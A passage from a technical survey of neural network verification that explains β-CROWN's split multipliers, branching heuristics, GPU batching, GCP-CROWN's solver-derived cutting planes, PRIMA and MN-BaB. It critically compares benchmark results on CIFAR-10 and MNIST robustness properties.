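The third step also produces candidate counterexamples. The verifier evaluates the real network at a point in the box where the linear function from the end of the backward pass is smallest. A negative value disproves the property. For the running network, the linear function at the root is 0.6 + 0.75x₂, which is smallest wherever x₂ = −1. At one of these points, (0, −1), f is 0.6, so the verifier has to continue. It stops when the list is empty, when it finds a counterexample, when the lowest bound and the lowest value found are close enough together, or when the list no longer fits in memory.

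A split in one layer narrows the possible ranges of neurons in all later layers, so the verifier could recompute the intermediate bounds for every child. BaBSR did this, which on a medium-sized convolutional network can mean computing thousands of extra bounds per subproblem. Wang and colleagues found this too slow. They keep the values from the root and update only the range of the neuron just split. The relaxation is looser than it would be with recomputed bounds, but the verifier can process many more subproblems. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, made the same choice in BaDNB, another GPU verifier. In each round BaDNB takes the subproblems with the lowest bounds.

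Contradictory splits, which Fast-and-Complete left to a linear program, need no separate check. Suppose two neurons have the pre-activations x − 0.5 and x + 0.5, and the verifier has split the first as active and the second as inactive. No x satisfies both conditions. With the same multiplier β on each, the added terms are

−β(x − 0.5) + β(x + 0.5) = β.

The input cancels, and the bound rises by β, which has no upper limit. Once the bound passes zero, the verifier discards the subproblem like any other. Split multipliers also handle ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), the counterexample on which the plain backward pass failed. In the leaf with the first neuron active and the second inactive, the bound is −|1 − β₁ + β₂|, which is zero at β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0.

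Twenty steps may be too few to push the bound of an empty subproblem above zero. The subproblem then stays on the list and wastes time, but it cannot cause a false proof. To prove completeness, Wang and colleagues assume that once a subproblem has no unstable neurons left, a line search picks each step size so that the ascent is certain to converge. They add that in most real cases the verifier finishes or runs out of time before it reaches such a subproblem.

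### Starting values and step sizes

The optimizer is Adam, a version of gradient ascent that scales each variable's step according to the recent size of its gradient. Wang and colleagues set the step size to 0.1 for α and 0.05 for β and multiply both by 0.98 after every step. The ascent is projected, meaning the verifier moves any α outside [0, 1] to the nearest end of that interval and resets any negative β to zero.

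Twenty steps is a small number for optimizing β. When a gradient keeps its sign, Adam moves the variable by about one step size each time, so a β that starts at zero can reach about 0.83 in 20 steps. In the running example, the active child of neuron 1 needs β = 0.75. If β starts at zero, the bound starts at −2.4, and the verifier uses 18 of its 20 steps to get back to the parent's bound of −0.15.

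A warm start avoids this. The child copies its parent's α and β, but the multiplier for the new split has no parent value to copy. If the neuron's coefficient w is positive, the relation between β and α gives an initial value of w(1 − α) for the active child and wα for the inactive child. Here these are 0.75 and 0.25, so both children start at the parent's bound of −0.15 and need no steps to recover it.

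Copying the multipliers is useful even if the new one starts at zero. After ten splits, the verifier has tuned nine of the ten multipliers, most of them several times. A multiplier whose best value is 5 can therefore approach it over several generations. Wang and colleagues do not give their starting values, and none of their ablations isolates the effect of a warm start.

### BaBSR and FSB

The most reliable way to choose a neuron would be to split each unstable neuron in turn, bound both children and keep the best split. Integer programmers call this full strong branching. This takes far too long with thousands of neurons, so verifiers estimate the result of each split.

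BaBSR's rule, which shares its name with the verifier, gets a score for every neuron from a single backward pass. Let a be the coefficient that the pass assigns to the neuron's post-activation. The score estimates how much the constant in the final bound would change if the neuron became linear, and ignores the effect on earlier layers. For a neuron whose weighted sum has no added constant, it comes to

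max(0, −a) · (−ul)/(u − l).

The fraction is the height of the triangle's upper edge above the ReLU at v = 0. A neuron with a positive coefficient doesn't use that edge and scores zero. If the neuron has an added constant, the score includes another term for it, and BaBSR uses the expression above as a backup when all the main scores are very small.

In the running network, neuron 1 has a = 1 and scores 0. Neuron 2 has a = −1, l = −2 and u = 2, so it scores 1. BaBSR therefore splits neuron 2 first, which immediately proves the property.

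De Palma and colleagues refined the rule into filtered smart branching (FSB). FSB changes the main score to favour splits that improve both children instead of only one, which keeps the tree balanced. It uses the scores only to select candidates, taking the neuron with the highest main score and the one with the highest backup score from every layer. It then computes actual bounds for both children of each candidate with a fast backward pass and chooses the candidate whose worse child has the highest bound. Base, the smallest of the three CIFAR-10 networks in the main comparison below, has 3,172 ReLUs in three layers, so FSB examines at most six candidates per subproblem. On the running network, neuron 2 would also win this comparison. Its worse child has a bound of 0.1 when neuron 1 takes the slope u/(u − l) = 0.5, while the worse child of neuron 1 has a bound of −2.4.

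### Why the work suits a GPU

All subproblems share the same network, so their weight matrices are identical. They differ in their slopes, splits and multipliers, which affect the backward pass only through the diagonal matrices D and S and the vector β. The verifier can therefore stack the coefficient rows of all the children and carry them through a layer in a single matrix product. With n = 1,024, there are up to 2,048 children. At a layer of 100 neurons that follows one of 1,024, the verifier then multiplies a matrix of up to 2,048 × 100 by a 100 × 1,024 matrix. Every child goes through the same operations in the same order, for the same number of gradient steps. The multipliers add little computation, since a subproblem at depth 12 has only 12 of them.

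The simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs, moves from corner to corner of the feasible region. Each move depends on the previous one, and the number of moves varies between subproblems. A GPU is fast when its many threads apply the same operation to different data, but a thousand simplex searches running in parallel would soon be performing different operations.

GPU memory limits the batch size, so fewer subproblems fit as the network grows. Using a 24 GB card, Wang and colleagues set n to between 1,024 and 4,096 for most of their small convolutional networks, 256 for a wider pair, and only 10 and 8 for the two largest CIFAR-10 networks. When n is that small, little of the advantage of batching across subproblems remains.

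Batching subproblems does not help unless the bounds are tight. Xu and colleagues tested this on the easier properties for the smallest CIFAR-10 network, where BaBSR with linear programs took 522 seconds on average. Batching with slopes set by a rule took 587 seconds, tuning the slopes without batching took 94, and doing both took 12.

Wang and colleagues also ran β-CROWN without a GPU. The clearest comparison is on their Deep network, where no property timed out and the search trees were the same size on all hardware. The average time was 47 seconds on one CPU core, 44 seconds on 16 cores and 5.7 seconds on the GPU. They suspect that the extra cores helped so little because of limits in the PyTorch library.

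### The CIFAR-10 comparison

The main test uses three CIFAR-10 classifiers, called Base, Wide and Deep, with 3,172, 6,244 and 3,756 ReLUs. Each classifier has 100 properties, and each property consists of an image, a perturbation size ε and one wrong label that the verifier must rule out. The time limit is one hour. The table gives the average time and the share of timeouts, and its last column gives the average number of branches on Base.

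| Verifier | Branching rule | Base | Wide | Deep | Branches, Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR with linear programs | BaBSR | 2,368 s, 36% | 2,871 s, 49% | 2,751 s, 39% | 1,021 |
| Fast-and-Complete | BaBSR | 695 s, 17% | 496 s, 9% | 106 s, 1% | 119,523 |
| β-CROWN | BaBSR | 226 s, 6% | 118 s, 3% | 6.1 s, 0% | 509,609 |
| BaDNB | FSB | 309 s, 7% | 166 s, 4% | 10.5 s, 0% | 38,239 |
| β-CROWN | FSB | 118 s, 3% | 78 s, 2% | 5.7 s, 0% | 208,018 |

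The GPU accounts for only part of the large speedup over linear programming. On a single CPU core, β-CROWN with FSB averaged 249 seconds on Base, about a tenth of BaBSR's time, although the better branching rule accounts for part of that difference. Wang and colleagues report a speedup of up to three orders of magnitude, based on a plot of how many properties each verifier solves within a given time. Average times give a factor of 20 on Base and about 480 on Deep, but these understate the difference because each run counts for at most an hour.

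We can compare bounding methods more closely in two pairs of rows, since each pair uses the same kind of branching. Xu and colleagues state that Fast-and-Complete used BaBSR's basic heuristic in all their experiments, so we compare it with β-CROWN with BaBSR. Fast-and-Complete leaves the split constraints out of its bounds, and on Base it has almost three times as many timeouts as the latter.

Unlike some rivals of β-CROWN, BaDNB respects the split constraints. It gives each layer its own copy of the neuron values, minimises over each layer separately in closed form, and uses multipliers to make the copies agree. As in β-CROWN, any values of the multipliers give a sound bound, and the best values reach the optimum of the linear program. But BaDNB needs one multiplier for every hidden neuron (3,172 per subproblem on Base), and according to Wang and colleagues the underlying method typically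 takes hundreds of iterations to converge. De Palma and colleagues reduce the work by starting with few iterations and adding more once they expect tighter bounds to be more worthwhile than further splits. BaDNB and β-CROWN therefore differ mainly in how quickly they get a good bound, and much less in which constraints they can use.

On Base and Wide, β-CROWN explored more branches than its counterpart in both pairs and was still faster. Dividing average branches by average time on Base gives about 2,250 branches per second for β-CROWN with BaBSR, against 170 for Fast-and-Complete. With FSB, β-CROWN's rate is about 1,760, against 120 for BaDNB. A fast verifier that fails to prove a property keeps adding branches until it reaches the one-hour limit, so the larger trees are not evidence of looser bounds. On Deep, where there were almost no timeouts, β-CROWN needed far fewer branches than Fast-and-Complete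 (205 against 2,455) and BaDNB (41 against 368).

The ratios in the table are only a rough comparison, because the verifiers ran on different hardware. Wang and colleagues ran β-CROWN on an RTX 3090, a fast graphics card at the time, but used the figures already reported for the other verifiers instead of rerunning them. Xu and colleagues used an older GTX 1080 Ti in their own paper, but on a different set of properties, and neither paper states which card produced the 695 seconds. Some of the difference in branches per second is therefore probably due to the hardware.

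The averages also depend heavily on a few timeouts. The paper does not explain how it counts these, but the numbers fit 3,600 seconds for each. If so, one timeout among 100 properties adds 36 seconds to the average, and β-CROWN's three timeouts on Base account for 108 of its 118 seconds. The difference between 7% and 3% is four properties. Without the timeouts, the average on Base would be about 100 seconds for Fast-and-Complete, 62 for BaDNB and 11 for β-CROWN with either branching rule. These averages cover slightly different properties, because each verifier failed on a different number. Even so, they suggest that β-CROWN is much faster on the properties it can solve, and that FSB helped on Base mostly by allowing it to solve three properties that had timed out.

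### What the multipliers contribute

Wang and colleagues ran a fairer test of the multipliers on the same 300 properties, switching off parts of the method while keeping the code, hardware and branching rule fixed. They tuned only α, only β, or both, and varied whether the verifier tuned the intermediate bounds jointly with the final bound.

Each intermediate bound has its own slopes, so jointly tuning a network with L layers of d neurons involves on the order of L²d² variables. Wang and colleagues let the neurons in a layer share one set of slopes, which reduces the number to about L²d. Fast-and-Complete used a single set for all bounds, which takes on the order of Ld variables.

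| Tuned variables | Joint tuning of intermediate bounds | Base | Wide | Deep | Branches, Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | no | 234 s, 6% | 148 s, 4% | 5.8 s | 260 |
| β | no | 174 s, 4% | 103 s, 2% | 5.7 s | 135 |
| α and β | no | 140 s, 3% | 91 s, 2% | 5.2 s | 100 |
| α | yes | 164 s, 4% | 149 s, 4% | 8.6 s | 66 |
| β | yes | 163 s, 4% | 89 s, 2% | 8.4 s | 52 |
| α and β | yes | 118 s, 3% | 78 s, 2% | 5.7 s | 41 |

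Tuning β matters more than tuning α, as Wang and colleagues conclude, although the two are practically equal on Base with joint tuning. The branch counts on Deep are the best evidence about tightness because no run there timed out, and they fall with every addition, from 260 to 41. But a smaller tree does not always save time. The fastest version on Deep leaves out joint tuning, because the properties are so easy that computing tighter intermediate bounds takes more time than it saves.

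Adding β to a verifier that already tunes α cuts the average time by 10% to 47%, depending on the network and on whether joint tuning is used. The gain is much larger in the main comparison, where β-CROWN took a third of Fast-and-Complete's time on Base and about a seventeenth on Deep, but the multipliers cannot account for all of it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in a note to another experiment that their own code with β switched off does better than the original Fast-and-Complete, because it tunes more slopes and is generally better implemented.

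### Stopping early

A verifier that runs out of time can still report the lowest bound among the open subproblems. If this bound is negative, it is a sound lower bound on f, because every subproblem that the verifier discarded has a bound of at least zero. Wang and colleagues used β-CROWN this way as an incomplete verifier, with a budget of minutes instead of an hour.

They measured verified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier can prove that no permitted perturbation changes the label. One of the networks is CNN-A-Adv, a small convolutional network for MNIST handwritten digits, tested with perturbations of up to 0.3 per pixel. Its developers had trained it against attacks but not to make proofs easier. The main competing method is SDP-FO, which uses semidefinite programming, a relaxation that is tighter than a linear program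 but much slower to solve. PRIMA uses linear constraints that each involve several neurons, and BigM+A.set combines branch and bound with a relaxation tighter than the triangle relaxation.

| Method | Verified accuracy | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Backward pass with tuned slopes, no branching | 14.0% | 2.7 s |
| Linear program, no branching | 14.0% | 40 s |
| SDP-FO | 43.4% | over 20 h |
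| PRIMA | 44.5% | 136 s |
| BigM+A.set | 63.0% | 117 s |
| β-CROWN code with β switched off | 66.0% | 49 s |
| β-CROWN with FSB | 70.5% | 21 s |

An attack broke enough images to show that no sound verifier could exceed 76.5%, so β-CROWN left only 6 percentage points undecided.

Most of the improvement comes from branching. Without it, the tuned backward pass and the linear program both reach only 14%, as expected from Salman and colleagues' earlier finding that the triangle relaxation itself is the obstacle. Fast branch and bound without multipliers reaches 66%, well above SDP-FO and PRIMA. Adding the multipliers raises this by 4.5 percentage points and cuts the time by more than half.

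On the other six networks in this test, which classify CIFAR-10 images, β-CROWN's lead over the better of SDP-FO and PRIMA is smaller, between 0.5 and 8.5 points. Each network was tested on 200 images, so half a point is one image. On one of the six, a wider network called CNN-B-Adv, β-CROWN verifies 46.5% of the images and the attack gives an upper bound of 65%, so 18.5% remain undecided. The SDP-FO figures come from that method's own paper, because a rerun would have taken about 5,400 GPU hours for one network. PRIMA ran on the same images as β-CROWN. Both used one GPU, but PRIMA used 20 CPU cores and β-CROWN used one.

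Verified accuracy depends only on whether each bound is above zero. To compare the bounds themselves, Wang and colleagues used 100 random images on each of two networks, CNN-A-Adv and CNN-B-Adv. They report that β-CROWN gave a tighter bound than SDP-FO for every image, running for 3 minutes per image while SDP-FO took 178 minutes on average. In the paper's code repository, *β-CROWN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe the same bounds a little more cautiously, as similar or better in quality. The repository also lists the configuration files for reproducing the experiments with α,β-CROWN, the larger verifier that now includes the method.

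A second test used nine older benchmark networks and 1,000 images for each. β-CROWN matched or beat PRIMA on all of them. On a small convolutional MNIST network, it verified 72.7% of images, compared with 59.8% for PRIMA and an upper limit of 73.2%. On a CIFAR-10 residual network, both verifiers reached the upper limit of 24.8%.

Four of the nine are small fully connected MNIST networks, and on these β-CROWN proved 8 to 19 points more than PRIMA. But for these networks, Wang and colleagues spent 80% of the time budget before branching on a conventional solver, which tightened some of the intermediate bounds by solving mixed-integer programs (linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers). They found the tighter bounds quite helpful on networks of this size, but the solver does not scale to much larger ones.

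## Cutting planes taken from mixed-integer solvers and multi-neuron relaxations

Conventional mixed-integer solvers can supply a verifier with cutting planes as well as tighten the intermediate bounds of small networks. In their work on GCP-CROWN, Zhang and colleagues found that the best verifiers of the time could time out on hard properties that a general-purpose solver settled fairly quickly, sometimes without branching. The solver ran on a CPU and computed bounds much more slowly. Its advantage came from cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that it added to the linear program before branching.

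To use such a solver, the verifier gives each unstable neuron an indicator s, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive, and describes the ReLU by

v̂ ≥ 0, v̂ ≥ v, v̂ ≤ us, v̂ ≤ v − l(1 − s).

With s = 1 these force v̂ = v, and with s = 0 they force v̂ = 0. The solver first lets s take any value between 0 and 1, which gives the triangle relaxation again. It then searches for cutting planes, or cuts, which are linear inequalities that every true state of the network satisfies but that exclude part of the relaxation. After that, it can branch on the indicators, much as a verifier splits neurons. GCP-CROWN accepts any cut, even one with indicators or with neurons from several layers. It gives each cut a multiplier λ ≥ 0 and adds the weighted cut to the bound, as β-CROWN does with a split constraint.

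Zhang and colleagues tested how well the commercial solver Gurobi does by itself when given the intermediate bounds from a backward pass with tuned slopes. On Base, the smallest of the three CIFAR-10 networks on which β-CROWN was tested, Gurobi used about 8,500 branches on average and β-CROWN about 208,000. Each failed on 3 of the 100 properties. Gurobi still took almost three times as long, 336 seconds compared with 118, because each of its branches took far longer.

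### How rounding produces a cut

Many classic cuts come from rounding. Suppose the constraints imply 2s₁ + 2s₂ ≤ 3, where s₁ and s₂ are binary indicators of whether two neurons are active. Then s₁ + s₂ ≤ 1.5, and since the left side is a whole number, s₁ + s₂ ≤ 1. The two neurons are therefore never active together, and the new cut removes fractional values that the relaxation allowed, such as s₁ = s₂ = 0.75.

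Most inequalities in a network also contain continuous quantities such as v̂, which cannot simply be rounded. Mixed-integer rounding allows for them. In the running network, neuron 2 has l = −2 and u = 2, so v̂₂ ≤ 2s and v̂₂ ≤ v₂ + 2(1 − s). The root's bound of −0.15 comes from a false state at x = (0.5, −1), where the relaxation allows v̂₂ = 1.75 with s = 0.875, although the true value is 1.5. Define

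w = (1 + x₁) + (2s − v̂₂).

Neither bracket can be negative, so w ≥ 0. Since v₂ = x₁ − x₂ is at most x₁ + 1, the second inequality gives v̂₂ ≤ x₁ + 3 − 2s, which in terms of w is

s ≤ 1/2 + w/4.

But s is a whole number. It must be 0 when w = 0, and it can only be 1 once w reaches 2. The straight line through these two points gives the tighter inequality s ≤ w/2. Substituting w back, the indicator cancels and the cut is

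v̂₂ ≤ 1 + x₁.

The cut requires v̂₂ ≤ 1.5 at the false state, which excludes that state. With λ = 1, the verifier adds v̂₂ − 1 − x₁ to f, which cancels v̂₂ and leaves 0.6 + v̂₁ − x₁. The slope α = 0.5 for neuron 1 then gives 0.6 + 0.5x₂, whose minimum is 0.1, so this one cut proves the property at the root without a split.

A Gomory cut uses the same kind of rounding but chooses its starting inequality differently. If an indicator is fractional at the relaxation's optimum found by the simplex method, the solver reads off an equation for that indicator and rounds it. The resulting cut always excludes that optimum, so the solver can solve the linear program again and repeat the step.

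### CPLEX on the CPU, branching on the GPU

GCP-CROWN can use a solver's cuts only if the solver can export them. Gurobi is usually faster on these problems but cannot export its cuts, so Zhang and colleagues used CPLEX. They turned off all branching in CPLEX and had it search for cuts at the root.

GCP-CROWN generates cuts and runs branch and bound in parallel. One process writes the network as a mixed-integer program and starts several copies of CPLEX on the CPU, one for each wrong label. Meanwhile, the main process begins branch and bound on the GPU. In every round it fetches any new cuts and uses them in all later bounds. Until the first cuts arrive, GCP-CROWN is the same as β-CROWN, so a slow solver does not hold up the search.

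The verifier can reuse root cuts in every subproblem instead of generating new ones. A root cut holds for every true state of the network in the input box, including the states in any subproblem. A cut derived by assuming v₁ ≥ 0 is unsafe to use without that assumption, because it may exclude true states in which neuron 1 is inactive. Using only root cuts also lets all subproblems in a batch share one set.

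When the verifier splits a neuron whose indicator appears in a cut, the indicator becomes a constant, 0 or 1. In *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025) point out that the formula with which GCP-CROWN originally computed its bound does not handle this case and could give incorrect results. For example, if a cut contains the term −3s, fixing s = 1 turns it into −3. Leaving out that constant would raise the bound by 3λ, possibly above the true minimum. The cut is still valid, and Zhou and colleagues extend the formula to include the fixed indicators.

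Because the cuts arrive gradually, Zhang and colleagues also changed the order of the search. When the open subproblems don't all fit in a batch, most verifiers take those with the lowest bounds first, but GCP-CROWN takes those with the highest. These need few or no cuts, so the verifier can close them while the cuts are still weak. If it began with the hardest subproblems, it would split them many times before better cuts arrived, and would then have to process all their descendants. It orders the wrong labels in the same way, starting with the one whose initial bound is closest to zero, so that CPLEX has the most time to work on the hard labels.

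### What the cuts contain

Zhang and colleagues examined the cuts for one benchmark, oval21, in detail. It has 30 instances with nine wrong labels each, which gives 270 properties. The backward pass with tuned slopes proves all but 39 hard ones. For these 39, CPLEX produced 65,647 cuts, an average of 1,683 per property, ranging from 318 to 4,162.

The analysis sorts the cuts by the variables they contain and does not say how many came from each family.

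| Cuts that contain | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| at least one indicator | 65,647 | 100% |
| variables from several layers | 65,301 | 99.5% |
| at least one input variable | 65,197 | 99.3% |
| at least one post-activation | 51,617 | 79% |
| at least one pre-activation | 23,600 | 36% |

Earlier bound propagation methods could not have used any of these cuts because those methods had no indicators. (The small example above is unusual because its indicator cancels.) Zhang and colleagues conclude from the second row that single-layer cuts are not the best in general. But this row is harder to interpret, because nearly every cut contains an input variable and they do not state whether the input counts as a layer. If it does, a cut linking one hidden layer to the input would count as spanning several layers.

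Before any branching, the average bound on the 39 properties was −2.54. The cuts raised the bound by 0.51 on average, with gains ranging from 0.04 to 1.54, and proved four properties without branching. The verifier still had to branch for the other 35. Because a tighter relaxation helps in every subproblem, even a modest gain at the root can shrink the tree considerably.

### PRIMA's constraints on small groups of neurons

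Verifiers used a more restricted kind of cut before GCP-CROWN. The triangle relaxation treats every neuron separately, so it can allow combinations of values that the neurons never take together. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) derives inequalities that hold jointly for several neurons in the same layer.

A simplified version of their own example shows the gain. Suppose the pre-activations of two neurons satisfy |v₁| + |v₂| ≤ 2. For any ReLU, 2v̂ = v + |v|, and adding this up over both neurons gives

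2v̂₁ + 2v̂₂ ≤ v₁ + v₂ + 2.

At v₁ = v₂ = 0, the two separate triangles allow each post-activation to reach 1, so their sum can reach 2. The joint inequality limits the sum to 1, and the true sum is 0.

To find such inequalities for real networks, PRIMA first encloses the group's pre-activations in a region by bounding each of them and their sums and differences, which takes 26 inequalities for a group of three. It then cuts the region into pieces in which every ReLU is linear, adds the post-activations as new coordinates, and computes inequalities that enclose all the pieces together. Computing the exact enclosure takes several minutes for a group of four. PRIMA instead adds the post-activations one at a time and allows the enclosure to be slightly too large, which is still sound and takes less than 50 milliseconds. Müller and colleagues found that this speed was best used to process many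 groups of three neurons rather than fewer large ones.

The simplified region limits what the constraints can prove. For the running network it is

|v₁| ≤ 3, |v₂| ≤ 2, |v₁ + v₂| ≤ 3, |v₁ − v₂| ≤ 3.

This region contains the points (v₁, v₂) = (0, 2) and (0, −2), although no input produces either. Averaging these points and their ReLU outputs with weights 7/8 and 1/8 gives v₁ = 0, v₂ = 1.5 and v̂₂ = 1.75, the false state that produces the root's bound. No inequality valid on the whole region can exclude this state, so the bound stays at −0.15. If the joint constraints used the exact region, which is a parallelogram, the bound would be 0.1.

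PRIMA passed its constraints to a linear programming solver on the CPU. Müller and colleagues called this solver their main bottleneck and suggested combining PRIMA with β-CROWN's GPU method in future work.

### MN-BaB

MN-BaB, the verifier presented in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, is such a combination. For each ReLU layer, it writes PRIMA's constraints as Pv̂ + P̂v ≤ p, where P and P̂ are matrices of coefficients, and gives every row a non-negative multiplier. The backward pass then has three steps at each layer instead of two:

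1. add the constraints, weighted by their multipliers, to the bound;
2. replace each ReLU by a line, chosen by the sign of its new coefficient;
3. add the split multipliers β.

The first step must come before the second because the constraints contain v̂. The first step can change a neuron's coefficient enough that the neuron needs a different line, or none at all, as happened to neuron 2 with λ = 1. As with β, any non-negative multipliers give a sound bound, and the verifier tunes them by gradient ascent together with α and β.

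The multipliers also help to choose the next split. A large multiplier indicates that its constraint strongly affects the bound. MN-BaB therefore sums each neuron's weighted coefficients over all the constraints in which it appears and splits the neuron with the highest total. This rule, called active constraint score branching (ACS), needs no extra backward pass.

Unlike β-CROWN, MN-BaB recomputes intermediate bounds after a split, but only for the layers after the split neuron's layer. A split in an early layer therefore takes much more computation than one in a late layer, and the verifier can divide each neuron's score by an estimate of the computation its split requires.

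The ablation uses two residual networks of 10,340 neurons each, A trained with weak regularisation and B with strong, and allows pixel changes of up to 1/255. The table gives the share of the first 100 test images that MN-BaB could verify and the average time. An attack showed that no verifier could exceed 75% on A or 71% on B.

| PRIMA's constraints | Branching rule | ResNet6-A | ResNet6-B |
|---|---|---|---|
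| no | no branching | 30%, 0.4 s | 58%, 0.7 s |
| yes | no branching | 39%, 13 s | 61%, 4.1 s |
| no | BaBSR | 42%, 247 s | 61%, 78 s |
| yes | BaBSR | 47%, 213 s | 63%, 66 s |
| yes | FSB | 45%, 240 s | 64%, 67 s |
| yes | ACS | 51%, 186 s | 65%, 52 s |
| yes | ACS, adjusted for cost | 55%, 171 s | 67%, 38 s |

With multi-neuron constraints, MN-BaB needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer subproblems to prove the same bound. But with BaBSR branching, the constraints let it verify only five more images on A and two more on B. Each bound takes longer to compute with the constraints, and the average times are largely determined by properties that time out with or without them. The new branching rule and the cost adjustment together increase the number of verified images more than the constraints do.

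MN-BaB verified 55 images on ResNet6-A, and β-CROWN verified 52. Both verified 67 on ResNet6-B, where MN-BaB took about a third of the time. On ResNet8-A, a deeper network, MN-BaB verified 23 images and β-CROWN verified 18. This difference of five images is the 28% gain reported in the abstract. With multi-neuron constraints and BaBSR branching, MN-BaB verified 47 images on ResNet6-A, fewer than β-CROWN's 52, so other differences between the two programs matter at least as much as the constraints.

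Research on such relaxations continues, for instance in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026).

### GCP-CROWN on the benchmarks

The 300 properties of Base, Wide and Deep form the oval20 benchmark. GCP-CROWN was the first verifier to settle all of them within the one-hour limit per property.

| Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep | Average branches (Base, Wide, Deep) |
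|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | 118.23 s, 3% timeouts | 78.32 s, 2% | 5.69 s, 0% | 208,018; 116,913; 41 |
| Gurobi with tuned intermediate bounds | 335.50 s, 3% | 203.87 s, 0% | 76.90 s, 0% | 8,523; 2,030; 1,364 |
| GCP-CROWN with cuts from CPLEX | 4.07 s, 0% | 3.02 s, 0% | 3.87 s, 0% | 2,581; 2,095; 111 |

On Base, Zhang and colleagues cut β-CROWN's average time by a factor of 29, but most of that average came from three timeouts. Without them, β-CROWN averaged about 11 seconds, so GCP-CROWN was perhaps two or three times as fast on a typical property. Its main achievement on Base was settling the three properties on which β-CROWN timed out, and its slowest proof on the whole benchmark took only a few minutes. On Deep, where β-CROWN had no timeouts, GCP-CROWN was slightly faster but used more branches.

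GCP-CROWN also had more hardware available. It kept all 16 CPU cores busy as well as the GPU, whereas β-CROWN needs only one core.

The oval21 benchmark uses the same three networks but is harder, and it has a time limit of 720 seconds. An attack finds counterexamples for 3 of its 30 instances, which leaves at most 27 to prove. The second benchmark, cifar10-resnet, has 72 instances on two residual networks. Both come from the 2021 edition of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers. The table includes the version of α,β-CROWN entered that year, which did not yet include GCP-CROWN. It also includes Venus2, which derives its own cuts from dependencies between neurons and uses a mixed-integer solver.

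| Verifier | Proved on oval21 | Average time | Proved on cifar10-resnet | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MN-BaB | 10 | 435 s | not run | – |
| α,β-CROWN, 2021 entry | 11 | 395 s | 58 | 100 s |
| Gurobi with tuned intermediate bounds | 15 | 301 s | 46 | 125 s |
| Venus2 | 17 | 387 s | not run | – |
| GCP-CROWN with cuts from CPLEX | 23 | 145 s | 63 | 53 s |

The text of the GCP-CROWN paper gives 22 verified instances for oval21, but the results in its table imply 23. The table lists timeouts on 13.33% of the 30 instances, which is four, and subtracting these and the three counterexamples leaves 23.

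Gurobi alone proved four more instances of oval21 than any competition entrant, which supports the original observation about solvers. On cifar10-resnet, Gurobi proved 12 fewer than α,β-CROWN, but the cuts still helped, since GCP-CROWN proved five more than α,β-CROWN.

The cuts probably contributed less than the increase from 11 to 23 on oval21 suggests. The 11 comes from the competition's records, so that run used code that was a year older and different hardware. Zhou and colleagues later reran both methods on another sample of 30 instances from the same benchmark, and GCP-CROWN proved 25 while β-CROWN proved 20.

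Zhang and colleagues left out the other six scored benchmarks of the 2021 competition. They explain that some have so few inputs that splitting the input works better than splitting neurons, that a mixed-integer solver can handle others directly, and that one consists mostly of false properties. These reasons are sensible, but the competition results therefore come from the kind of problem for which cuts are most useful.

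A third test used the seven networks from the earlier comparison of β-CROWN with SDP-FO, with 200 images per network. The table shows verified accuracy as a percentage. The time limit per property was 200 seconds for GCP-CROWN and 600 seconds for MN-BaB and Gurobi.

| Network | β-CROWN | MN-BaB | Gurobi | GCP-CROWN | Upper limit from attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 70.5 | not run | 56.5 | 72.0 | 76.5 |
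| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 44.0 | 42.5 | 46.0 | 48.5 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv-4 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 48.5 | 48.5 | 49.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 41.5 | 35.0 | 32.5 | 47.5 | 53.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix-4 | 50.5 | 49.0 | 52.5 | 55.5 | 57.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 46.5 | not run | 27.0 | 48.5 | 65.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv-4 | 54.0 | not run | 52.5 | 59.0 | 63.5 |

GCP-CROWN improves on β-CROWN everywhere, by 1.5 to 6 points. MN-BaB does no better than β-CROWN on any of the four networks it could run, so the benefit of PRIMA's constraints did not make up for the time they took there. In the later rerun by Zhou and colleagues, GCP-CROWN's gains are a little smaller, at most 5 points, and β-CROWN is half a point ahead on the MNIST network.

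### Where the solver stops helping

CNN-B-Adv has the largest remaining gap. It has 16,634 neurons, compared with 6,244 for CNN-A-Mix. Gurobi alone does very badly on it, and the cuts close only 2 of the 18.5 points that β-CROWN left undecided. Size is not the only factor, since CNN-B-Adv-4 has the same architecture and gains 5 points.

The benefit disappears on much larger networks. Zhou and colleagues ran both methods on three benchmarks of CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet image classifiers with 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters.

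| Benchmark | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN with cuts from CPLEX | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| cifar100-tinyimagenet-2022 | 70 proved, 17.5 s | 69 proved, 19.1 s | 95 |
| cifar100-2024 | 119 proved, 15.5 s | 119 proved, 19.3 s | 168 |
| tinyimagenet-2024 | 135 proved, 28.9 s | 134 proved, 31.6 s | 157 |

The mixed-integer program grows with the network, and the solver may not return any cuts before the time limit. A Gomory cut, for instance, starts from the optimum of the relaxation, so the solver must first solve the full linear program at least once, which is the slow computation that the backward pass was designed to avoid. Because the solver runs in parallel with the verifier, the verifier can continue without cuts as β-CROWN, only a few seconds slower. Zhang and colleagues named the reliance on a general-purpose solver as a limitation and suggested that cuts based on the structure of the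 verification problem might be stronger and faster to find.

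## Cutting planes inferred from verified subproblems

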